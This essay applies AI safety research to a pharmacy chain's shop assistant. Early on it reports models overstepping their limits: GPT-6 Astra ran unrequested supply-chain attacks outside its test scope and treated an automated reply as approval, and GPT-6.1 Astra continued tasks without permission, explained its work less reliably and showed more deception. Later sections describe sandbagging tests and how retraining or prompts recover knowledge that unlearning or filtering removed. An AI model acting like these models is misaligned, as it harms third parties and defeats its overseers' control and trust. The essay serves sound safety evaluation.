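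All of these tests put models in situations designed to make them fail. To estimate what happens in everyday work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had an automated monitor look for misconduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent). Most of the pharmacy's conversations will also be uneventful, but the chain needs to know how often the model fails both with ordinary customers and with customers who pressure it.

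### Two cases from September 2026

On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave the model simulated security tests and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block this kind of activity. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the software was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

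OpenAI's system card reports an AISI evaluation of the same kind, with a lower rate. When the stated scope didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI edited the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The 12 and 29.2 per cent rates are too far apart for either to count as the model's fixed rate of disobedience. The fall from 60 to 2 is more instructive, because one clarification removed nearly all of the attacks. The few that remained went against an explicit limit.

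This pattern fits OpenAI's explanation of the misconduct it sees in coding work, which it attributes to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security, it sometimes treated this reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

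This case is weak evidence of how often a shop assistant would break its rules. AISI chose very difficult tasks, told the model that earlier attempts had failed, and left internet access apparently open. Nobody gives a pharmacy assistant a task like that. Completing an attack also takes skill, so GPT-5.5's clean record may reflect inability as well as restraint. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it might behave differently where the damage would be real. An incident that AISI disclosed from one of its own cyber tests weakens this last doubt, because AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The effect of a gap in the wording does carry over to the shop. An assistant with a payment tool and an instruction that mentions only refunds is in a similar position to Astra with a scope that didn't mention the internet.

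In the other case, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, but less prone to giving up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

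OpenAI hasn't published rates, so nobody outside the company can say how serious these failures were, and they arose in long tasks that the model carried out on its own. Still, they show that a newer version can be more capable and less obedient than the one before. A rate measured on one version doesn't transfer to the next, which matters to a chain whose supplier updates the model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes its skill at cyber-attacks, but that doesn't show whether it stays within its scope any better.

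The trade-off that Jain describes is easier for a shop. A coding assistant that gives up at the first obstacle is nearly useless, whereas a pharmacy assistant that gives up passes the customer to a member of staff. The chain can therefore accept much of what OpenAI calls laziness. But it doesn't train the large model, so it gets whatever balance the developer chose for customers with harder tasks.

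### What instructions do well

An instruction can cover harms that inability does not prevent, such as inventing a dose or promising a refund in the chat. Whichever build the chain chooses, an instruction is one of the few measures it has against these two failures.

A well-trained model may also respect limits that nobody wrote down. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding system, but didn't explicitly forbid them to attack it. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. An explicit prohibition can't explain Astra's restraint, because none covered the target. OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's results with an incomplete scope support that warning.

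Instructions can also depend on the circumstances. The chain may want the same model to discuss doses with its own pharmacists but not with customers, and instructions allow this. If a developer removed the knowledge from the model, nobody could get it, including the pharmacists. The weakness of relying on instructions here, according to Wybitul, is that a model usually judges who is asking from what the user has typed, and anyone can type that they are a pharmacist. He proposes that the surrounding system check credentials before it releases sensitive material. Staff at the chain already log in to its software, so the assistant could rely on the login instead.

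Finally, an instruction is quick to change. If customers start getting goodwill vouchers out of the assistant, someone can add a rule against them to the prompt the same morning. Retraining the model takes longer and may disrupt behavior that already worked. However, a careless edit to the prompt takes effect just as quickly as a good one.

All of this assumes that the model understands its instructions, which the small build is less likely to do. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested whether models keep following instructions over long conversations, and found that a system prompt setting out the requirements helped the more capable models most. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the test, lost the most when the prompt was removed, while Llama 4 became about 2 per cent more robust. Llama 4 is far larger than the chain's three-billion-parameter model. A model that small might read "don't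 discuss doses unless a pharmacist has joined the chat" as permission to discuss doses, or miss the exception and refuse everyone. The small build also learned its job from past dialogues, in which staff sometimes agreed to refunds. If the chain adds prohibitions to the small build as a second safeguard, it can't assume the wording that works on the large model will also work on the small one.

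## Testing whether a model really lacks a capability

If the small build has no usable knowledge of doses, the pharmacy chain doesn't need it to obey an instruction about them. But the chain has to show that the knowledge is missing, and testers can only observe the model failing to give doses. They then have to argue that it failed because it lacks the knowledge, not because they asked badly.

Testers usually replace the harm itself with proxy tasks that they can safely set and mark. In what Clymer and colleagues call the standard structure, testers list the ways to cause the harm and design proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to use them. They then fine-tune the model on those tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it can't cause the harm. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, because otherwise the failure is weak evidence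 that the model lacks them.

### From the harm to the proxy task

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this structure to cyber-attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them worked at the British institute now called AISI. Their template starts with the broad claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. They separate novel attacks from conventional ones, which people understand from experience, and divide the conventional ones into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

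Goemans and colleagues require the developer to test at least the easiest risk models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. Skipping the harder ones saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for the model. That assumption can be wrong, since a language model may recite a fact that a pharmacist would have to look up and still miscount the tablets in a box.

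The proxy tasks in the example are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The developer also needs a pass mark tied to human skill, since the claim here is that a non-expert using the model won't reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Setting that mark properly means testing real non-experts and apprentices. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data of this kind.

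The step from the exercises to the attacks assumes that anything able to cause the harm would pass the proxy task. If so, a model that fails the task can't cause the harm. The assumption is true only if the task is no harder than causing the harm. An exam on adjusting doses for patients with kidney disease would be a poor proxy for the pharmacy, because a model could fail every question and still know the usual dose of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. Goemans and colleagues require only that the exercises be strong indicators of real ability, so failure makes the harm unlikely rather than impossible.

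Goemans and colleagues acknowledge many of the template's weaknesses. They assume, without giving evidence, that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every main reason why a test might miss an ability. Commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Adding up scores from separate exercises may also miss what a model can do when it combines skills. In the template, each claim is either true or false, although doubts accumulate. If an argument needs eight independent claims and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each, they should be only about 66 per cent sure that all eight are true.

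The argument is weakest for novel attacks, because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer instead promises to monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary. Monitoring detects a capability only after somebody has used it, so this isn't really an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues add that harm may occur faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

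The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short summary of the template, advises being less confident in the argument the closer a model's results are to the pass mark. The pharmacy chain starts close to that mark because even a weak model may know a common dose.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

To prove that a model can do something, a tester needs one success that others can reproduce. No number of failures proves that it can't, since a different prompt might have worked. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts this in terms of odds. If a test wrongly reports a capability in one of every hundred models that lack it, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by a hundred. If a capable model would rarely succeed at the test, a failure leaves the odds almost unchanged.

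A model can fail a test for reasons other than inability. The prompt may have been poorly written, the model may have needed a tool such as a web browser, or a little more fine-tuning might have brought out the skill. A model might also underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a way to check whether elicitation would uncover a hidden ability. The researchers trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skills without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a restricted field. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only judge answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for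 good ones. This often worked too, but less reliably. The experiment supports Clymer and colleagues, who treat failure after fine-tuning on demonstrations as strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods demonstrated. The experiment isn't conclusive, because a deliberately locked ability may differ from one that testers failed to bring out.

Ordinary tests can miss much of what a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam,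 which tests expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models. Scores on two programming benchmarks rose by 1.3 points or less, because testers already use large budgets for them.

The medical results are the most relevant to a pharmacy. On HealthBench, which scores answers in conversations about health against criteria written by doctors, a much larger token budget added only 0.3 points to the models' scores. Letting the models answer again raised the share of runs that reached a fixed score by 14.2 percentage points, and 90 per cent of that gain came within three answers. The gain was still 12.7 points when the models got no hint about whether an answer was right. Someone who had tried only larger budgets would have concluded that the models could do no better.

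McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, although models often gave a worse answer after a good one. A patient wouldn't know which answer to trust, so this scoring may overstate how useful the models are. It still suits the chain, because a single answer containing a dose breaks the chain's rule.

A model's test results also depend on the software around it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks using three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps and give it tools. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if they count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, so the way the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the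 whole difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

Closing such gaps can be cheap. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025) spent less than $36 on computing to raise a system's score on a set of security exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting score. They advise testers to keep increasing the number of attempts until scores stop rising, and to show that they have done so.

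It is less clear how much effort is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends eliciting as much capability as a motivated bad actor would, but notes that there is no clear place to stop, because some further improvement is always possible. The pharmacy chain should fine-tune the model when testing it, even though customers can only rephrase and persist in the chat window. A million conversations a year will include wordings that the testers never imagined, and fine-tuning is a rough substitute for trying them, because if direct training can't get the model to give a dose, a clever question probably can't either.

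### What a run of failures is worth

Suppose that a model gives a dose with probability p each time somebody asks, and that testers ask n times independently. The probability of getting no doses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 95 per cent upper bound, testers take the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, because with any higher p a clean result would be rarer still:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

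Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. Three hundred clean trials give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. A bound of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. Kaur doesn't dismiss such suites, since most are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

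The chain can run fewer trials by testing only conversations in which a failure could occur. Suppose it will tolerate ten failures a year, and 20,000 of its million conversations involve a question about the dose of a prescription drug. Its limit is then one failure per 2,000 of those conversations, which takes 6,000 trials without a failure to support.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Customers affected per 20,000 who ask, at most |
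|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 |

The saving depends on assuming that the other 980,000 conversations produce no doses. That assumption is plausible for questions about opening hours, but confirming it to the same standard would again take about 300,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 25 variants of each of 12 questions, the results for variants of the same question will tend to be similar. Even if their correlation is just 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 300 trials count as about 88 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation.

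A skilled questioner who adapts each question to the last reply has run only one trial, however many questions he asks, but that trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose he gets the right dose from nine in ten models that have learned it and, through lucky guesses, from one in ten that haven't. He is then nine times as likely to fail with a model that hasn't learned the dose, so one failure multiplies the odds that the model hasn't learned it by nine. A second failure, by a different questioner starting afresh, multiplies them by nine again. In an illustration with the same rates, Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts with a low success rate would need about 4,400 prompts to match one such attempt.

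To find out whether the questioner succeeds nine times in ten, testers have to try his methods on a model known to have the capability. Researchers call this a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their methods succeed on them.

The 3/n bound covers only the kinds of task and elicitation that the testers tried. After six thousand clean answers to direct questions in English, the model could still give a dose every time someone asks in Spanish, or asks how many boxes will last a month. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries.

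The bound also doesn't depend on why the model gave no doses. The large model might pass the same 6,000 trials by following its instruction, and the chain could claim the same failure rate for it. The small build has an advantage only if its clean record extends to questions that nobody tried, and the statistics can't establish that. The evidence for it comes from elicitation, in which testers remove the restrictions and train the model as hard as possible to give doses.

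### Testing the small pharmacy model

The small build is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, whose training text very probably mentioned common medicines. The chain should therefore start by testing it on the most widely prescribed drugs, which correspond to the easiest risk model. If the build contains no information about those, it is unlikely to contain the doses of rare ones.

Testers should try every way they can think of that a customer might get a dose from the model. He might ask outright, ask how many boxes he needs for a month, give a child's weight, or suggest an amount and ask whether it is too much. Testers should vary the brand names, spellings and languages, and ask again after a refusal. They should first remove the system prompt and any output filter, because the claim that the model is unable to give a dose has to hold without them. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions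 are weak evidence of knowledge, since a model can get half of them right by chance.

Testers should record whether each reply states a dose and whether that dose is correct, because a model that invents doses could pass a test of inability and still break the chain's rule.

Fine-tuning complicates the test because it may teach the model what the chain hopes it doesn't know. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes training that draws out a latent capability from training that teaches a new one, and notes that a latent capability may look the same as an absent one in a model's behaviour. If testers train the small build on the dose of amoxicillin and then ask for it, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model knew the dose before training. They could instead train the model on pharmacists' answers about 100 prescription drugs and ask about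 100 others. The training would show the model how to answer without supplying the doses in the test. Closely related drugs should go in the same set, because their doses are often similar.

A model can guess some answers, such as certain doses, so the test also needs a comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes comparing the model under test with control models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behaviour. The method fine-tunes only a small random fraction of a model's parameters and measures how much of the behaviour the model then shows, relative to full fine-tuning. A model should need less change to show a behaviour it has already learned.

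The chain's control might be a model of about three billion parameters whose original training text contained little medicine, fine-tuned on the same 100 drugs. Suppose it gets 20 of the other 100 right by guessing. Chance would typically move that score by about four either way (one standard deviation). A score of 22 from the small build would therefore show no sign of knowledge, but a score of 35 would be nearly four standard deviations above guessing and would refute the claim that it has no usable knowledge of doses.

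A model can have a low average score but still answer correctly about a few drugs every time, so testers should ask again, in new wordings, about each drug it got right. Even repeated correct answers may be luck if the model gives every antibiotic the same dose. Drugs with unusual schedules are better tests. For example, patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week instead of daily. If the model repeatedly gives the right schedule for even one such drug, the chain can no longer claim that the model is unable to give dosing advice.

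The large model, with its prompt removed, can serve as the positive control. If testers can't get doses out of that model either, their methods are too weak for the small build's failures to be good evidence of inability. A well-run test would probably find that the small build knows the doses of at least a few common drugs. The chain could then no longer rely on inability and would need a filter, an instruction or a different model.

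### Starting the argument earlier

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases that rest on tests of a finished model. They compare frontier AI with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. In their view, frontier AI developers typically argue in safety cases that a system is safe because they looked for problems at deployment and found none.

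They also object that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. This is partly a matter of notation, since Goemans and colleagues explain the connection in their text. But writing out the full argument might have exposed the underlying problem. Evidence of good monitoring shows how the developer would respond to a dangerous capability, not that the model lacks it.

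Feakins and colleagues propose that developers first identify hazards, or potential sources of harm, before they build the system. Developers would eliminate the hazards they can and make the rest less likely or less severe. Someone with responsibility for the risk would then decide whether to accept what remains. British safety regulation requires that risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a developer may stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Developers would record each hazard and the action taken on it in a hazard log. They would use these records in the safety case, which would have separate arguments for development, deployment and the period afterwards, and they would keep it up to date until they retired the system.

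The criticism is a little hard on Goemans and colleagues, who say they are writing about deployment decisions and provide for revising the safety case after release. Feakins and colleagues don't show that their own approach would make AI systems safer, and they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to systems this uncertain. Their point about development is still good, because considering how a system was developed would give an inability argument a source of evidence besides tests the model failed.

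One entry in the chain's hazard log might read "assistant states the dose of a prescription drug". It would list the ways testers had found to cause this, their test results, the manager who accepted the remaining risk and the date of the next test. It would also record what text the model had learned from. If a supplier could show that the training data contained nothing about prescription drug doses, the chain would have a reason to expect the model to fail even on questions its testers never thought to ask. The chain probably can't show this, because the small build began as somebody else's general model.

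## Producing a model that lacks a capability

A developer who wants a model to lack a capability can choose a small model, fine-tune a model narrowly, use unlearning to suppress what a model already knows, or filter the relevant subject out of the training data. The pharmacy chain's small build uses the first two methods, which are the cheapest but don't target any particular knowledge.

### Choosing a small model

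A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, and it tends to keep the ones that appear most often in its training text. A small model is therefore less likely to know the dose of a rare drug than of a common one, and customers mostly ask about common drugs.

A model's medical knowledge depends on its training text as well as its size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on general web pages. They switched to educational pages to give the models some medical knowledge to lose. They also used fairly little training text for the models' size. Companies usually train small commercial models on far more, so the chain's model may have more medical knowledge than a research model of the same size.

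Another way to get a small model is to prune a large one by cutting out the parts that contribute least to a chosen task. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) tried this on a toy task, recognising handwritten even digits. Pruning a general network reached 97 per cent accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than training a small network from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger network. Pruning language models is riskier. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models did reasonably well on the mathematics problems that developers had mostly used to repair them after pruning, but often gave nonsensical answers to other kinds of question. A retail chain that pruned a model for shop work couldn't predict which medical facts the model would retain.

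### Fine-tuning narrowly

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined what fine-tuning does inside a network. They built small models with known abilities, including one that could count how often a particular letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned this model to count a different letter. In some cases, the two letters' counts differed by the same amount in every fine-tuning example, so the model could answer correctly by keeping its old counter and adding a constant.

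In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities and typically put an addition over them, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps on some of the original data, could bring the old behaviour back. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories, though those models are still very different from a commercial assistant.

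If the small build works the same way, its fine-tuning taught it to talk like a shop assistant and left most of its other knowledge in place. Training on conversations about opening hours doesn't require changing the weights that store the dose of amoxicillin, although it may change some of them by accident. The dialogues could also teach the model doses, because staff sometimes read a label out to a customer. The chain would have to search its records for doses before training on those records.

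### Unlearning

Unlearning targets particular knowledge. A simple form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make text on the unwanted subject less likely. Developers usually also train the model on other text to protect the rest of its abilities. A widely used alternative, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the network's internal activity when the subject comes up and is designed to preserve it otherwise.

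A model that has gone through this process may answer questions on the subject no better than chance. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the information was gone or the model had only stopped showing it. They used facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of historical events. They applied unlearning to all of these facts in a model with eight billion parameters, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. As in the chain's test with two sets of 100 drugs, any correct answers beyond those expected from guessing must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

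They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The lowest rate they found for any method on knowledge from the model's original training was 88 per cent, which is the rate if the original scores 75 per cent and the unlearned model 66. With the same original score, a model that had lost everything and guessed among four options would recover only a third, so unlearning had hidden most of the facts without removing them.

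Deeb and Roger recovered less of the unlearned information when it consisted of invented birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Later methods have improved on these results without overturning them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few relevant examples fully restored the unlearned knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Retraining on biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that consistently reduced how much knowledge retraining recovered, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well beforehand. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and keeping other abilities, but retraining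 still recovered some of the forgotten knowledge. The retraining used the forgotten material itself, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows why a buyer who hears that a model resists retraining should check that it still works. It retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already wrecked their general behaviour.

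The pharmacy's customers can't retrain the assistant, but they might still recover knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. Deeb and Roger cite earlier research in which hand-written prompts extracted supposedly unlearned information from RMU models, and in which changing the format of the questions recovered information after another unlearning method was used. Unlearning doses is therefore closer to training the assistant to refuse than to making it ignorant of them.

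### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge of this biology through harmless related facts, such as which kinds of virus scientists use to carry genes into cells.

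Their filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. In the second, a classifier that the researchers had trained partly on documents labelled by experts checked the rest and discarded those that were about the subject. This stage avoids discarding harmless articles that only mention pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

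The strong version of the filter discarded every document the word search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. The weak version did the same in that phase, but used both the word search and the classifier on the smaller, more specialised set of text used at the end of training. It removed 4.96 per cent of that set, compared with 9.36 per cent for the strong version.

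The standard test for whether a model lacks the knowledge has four options per question, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they found no loss compared with the unfiltered model.

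They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text on the subject, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

One of those methods, circuit breaking, adds small trainable components to a finished model. These scramble the model's internal processing of the unwanted subject while preserving its processing of everything else. Before any retraining, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. It did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions and somewhat worse when the model couldn't compare the options. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly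 recovered its performance on the subject, while the filtered models did no better than before.

This is the most useful result for a business, because businesses often fine-tune their models. The chain will want to retrain its assistant when it opens new branches or changes its delivery service. If circuit breaking were the safeguard, such an update could accidentally undo it. A filtered model would still lack knowledge of doses as long as the new dialogues contained none.

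O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge by training models on biology texts that another model had rewritten to be false. This didn't substantially suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A pharmacy would also have to consider that an assistant taught false doses might repeat them to customers.

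### How much it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps is a long attack by the standards of this research, but it isn't expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who had suitable text.

They also ran their own experiment, removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins instead of words. The models had up to three billion parameters. The largest were much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but just as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost that rose with the size of the model and was between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case.

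O'Brien and colleagues expected the text to be harder to get, since the data and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000. Getting the text is a much bigger obstacle to restoring knowledge of weapons than knowledge of doses, which anyone can copy from the leaflets in medicine boxes. Still, only someone with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it. For a shop that keeps the weights on its own servers, the ease of undoing a filter matters mainly if somebody steals the weights or an employee retrains the model carelessly.

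### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text and misses unwanted passages in the documents that remain. A page about hydroponic farming, for example, may contain one sentence on food poisoning. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology, which makes their experiment the closest to the pharmacy's problem.

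The most thorough version of the filtering replaced every medical token with a placeholder that the model wasn't trained to predict. At 1.8 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU. The effect on medical text grew with model size, so it might be larger at three billion parameters.

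In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine, and added suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens, and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The table compares the methods at about one billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers, and the table gives its increase over an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers.

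| Method | Rise in loss on biology questions | Rise in loss on medical questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

RMU did the most damage to the model's medical answers, but retraining on very little text reversed it. Suppression during training did nearly as much damage, and reversing it took about 14 times as much text. A test of the finished model would have ranked RMU first, so such a test is a poor guide to how hard the lost knowledge is to restore.

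Suppression took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. Both amounts are small, however. Undoing suppression took two million tokens, which is roughly 1.5 million words or about fifteen long books, and undoing filtering took 0.10 million, which is less than one long book. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested eventually gave way.

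These amounts look much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two experiments measured different things. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it learns many facts from them. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting and size, and none had much more than a billion parameters, so their results are promising but not conclusive.

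### What removal costs

Any filter aimed at one subject also weakens the model's knowledge of related subjects, as the biology column shows. For the pharmacy, that includes knowledge it needs to do business. The assistant has to recognise "amoxicillin 500 mg" when a customer asks whether it is in stock, but a medical filter would remove such phrases. The chain could use its shop dialogues to teach the model drug names again, but package sizes and strengths reveal part of the dose.

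Removal would also deprive the chain's pharmacists of the knowledge, but several groups are working on models that can serve both staff and customers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers what a model learns about a subject into chosen parameters, which the developer removes after training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) isolates subjects from one another so that a developer can give different users access to different ones. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results closely matched those of data filtering. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a network with many specialised parts, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token. The developer removes the experts on the hazardous subject from the public model and keeps the full model for authorised users. If a supplier offered a model with such a design,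 the chain could run one version for customers and another behind the staff login.

All of these methods require someone to decide, before training, what the model must not know. A developer who later wants to filter something else has to retrain the model from scratch. Adding knowledge is easier than removing it, and Rathi and Radford think a developer could put filtered material back fairly efficiently.

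Knowing what the filter removed is also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues measured factual knowledge with questions, and note that their test doesn't directly measure the ability to cause harm, which may take other skills. Rathi and Radford likewise trained their filter to recognise text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. An average can also hide large differences. In the protein experiment, Maiwald and colleagues found a large loss in predicting mutations for the family of viruses that includes HIV and almost none for the family that includes influenza, although they had filtered out both. For doses, which depend mostly on facts, this unevenness is more worrying than the gap between fact and skill.

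Filtering training data seems to remove knowledge but not tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a model learns a precise fact from a small number of documents, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude. If they are right, filtering won't stop an assistant from promising refunds.

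### What the pharmacy chain could afford

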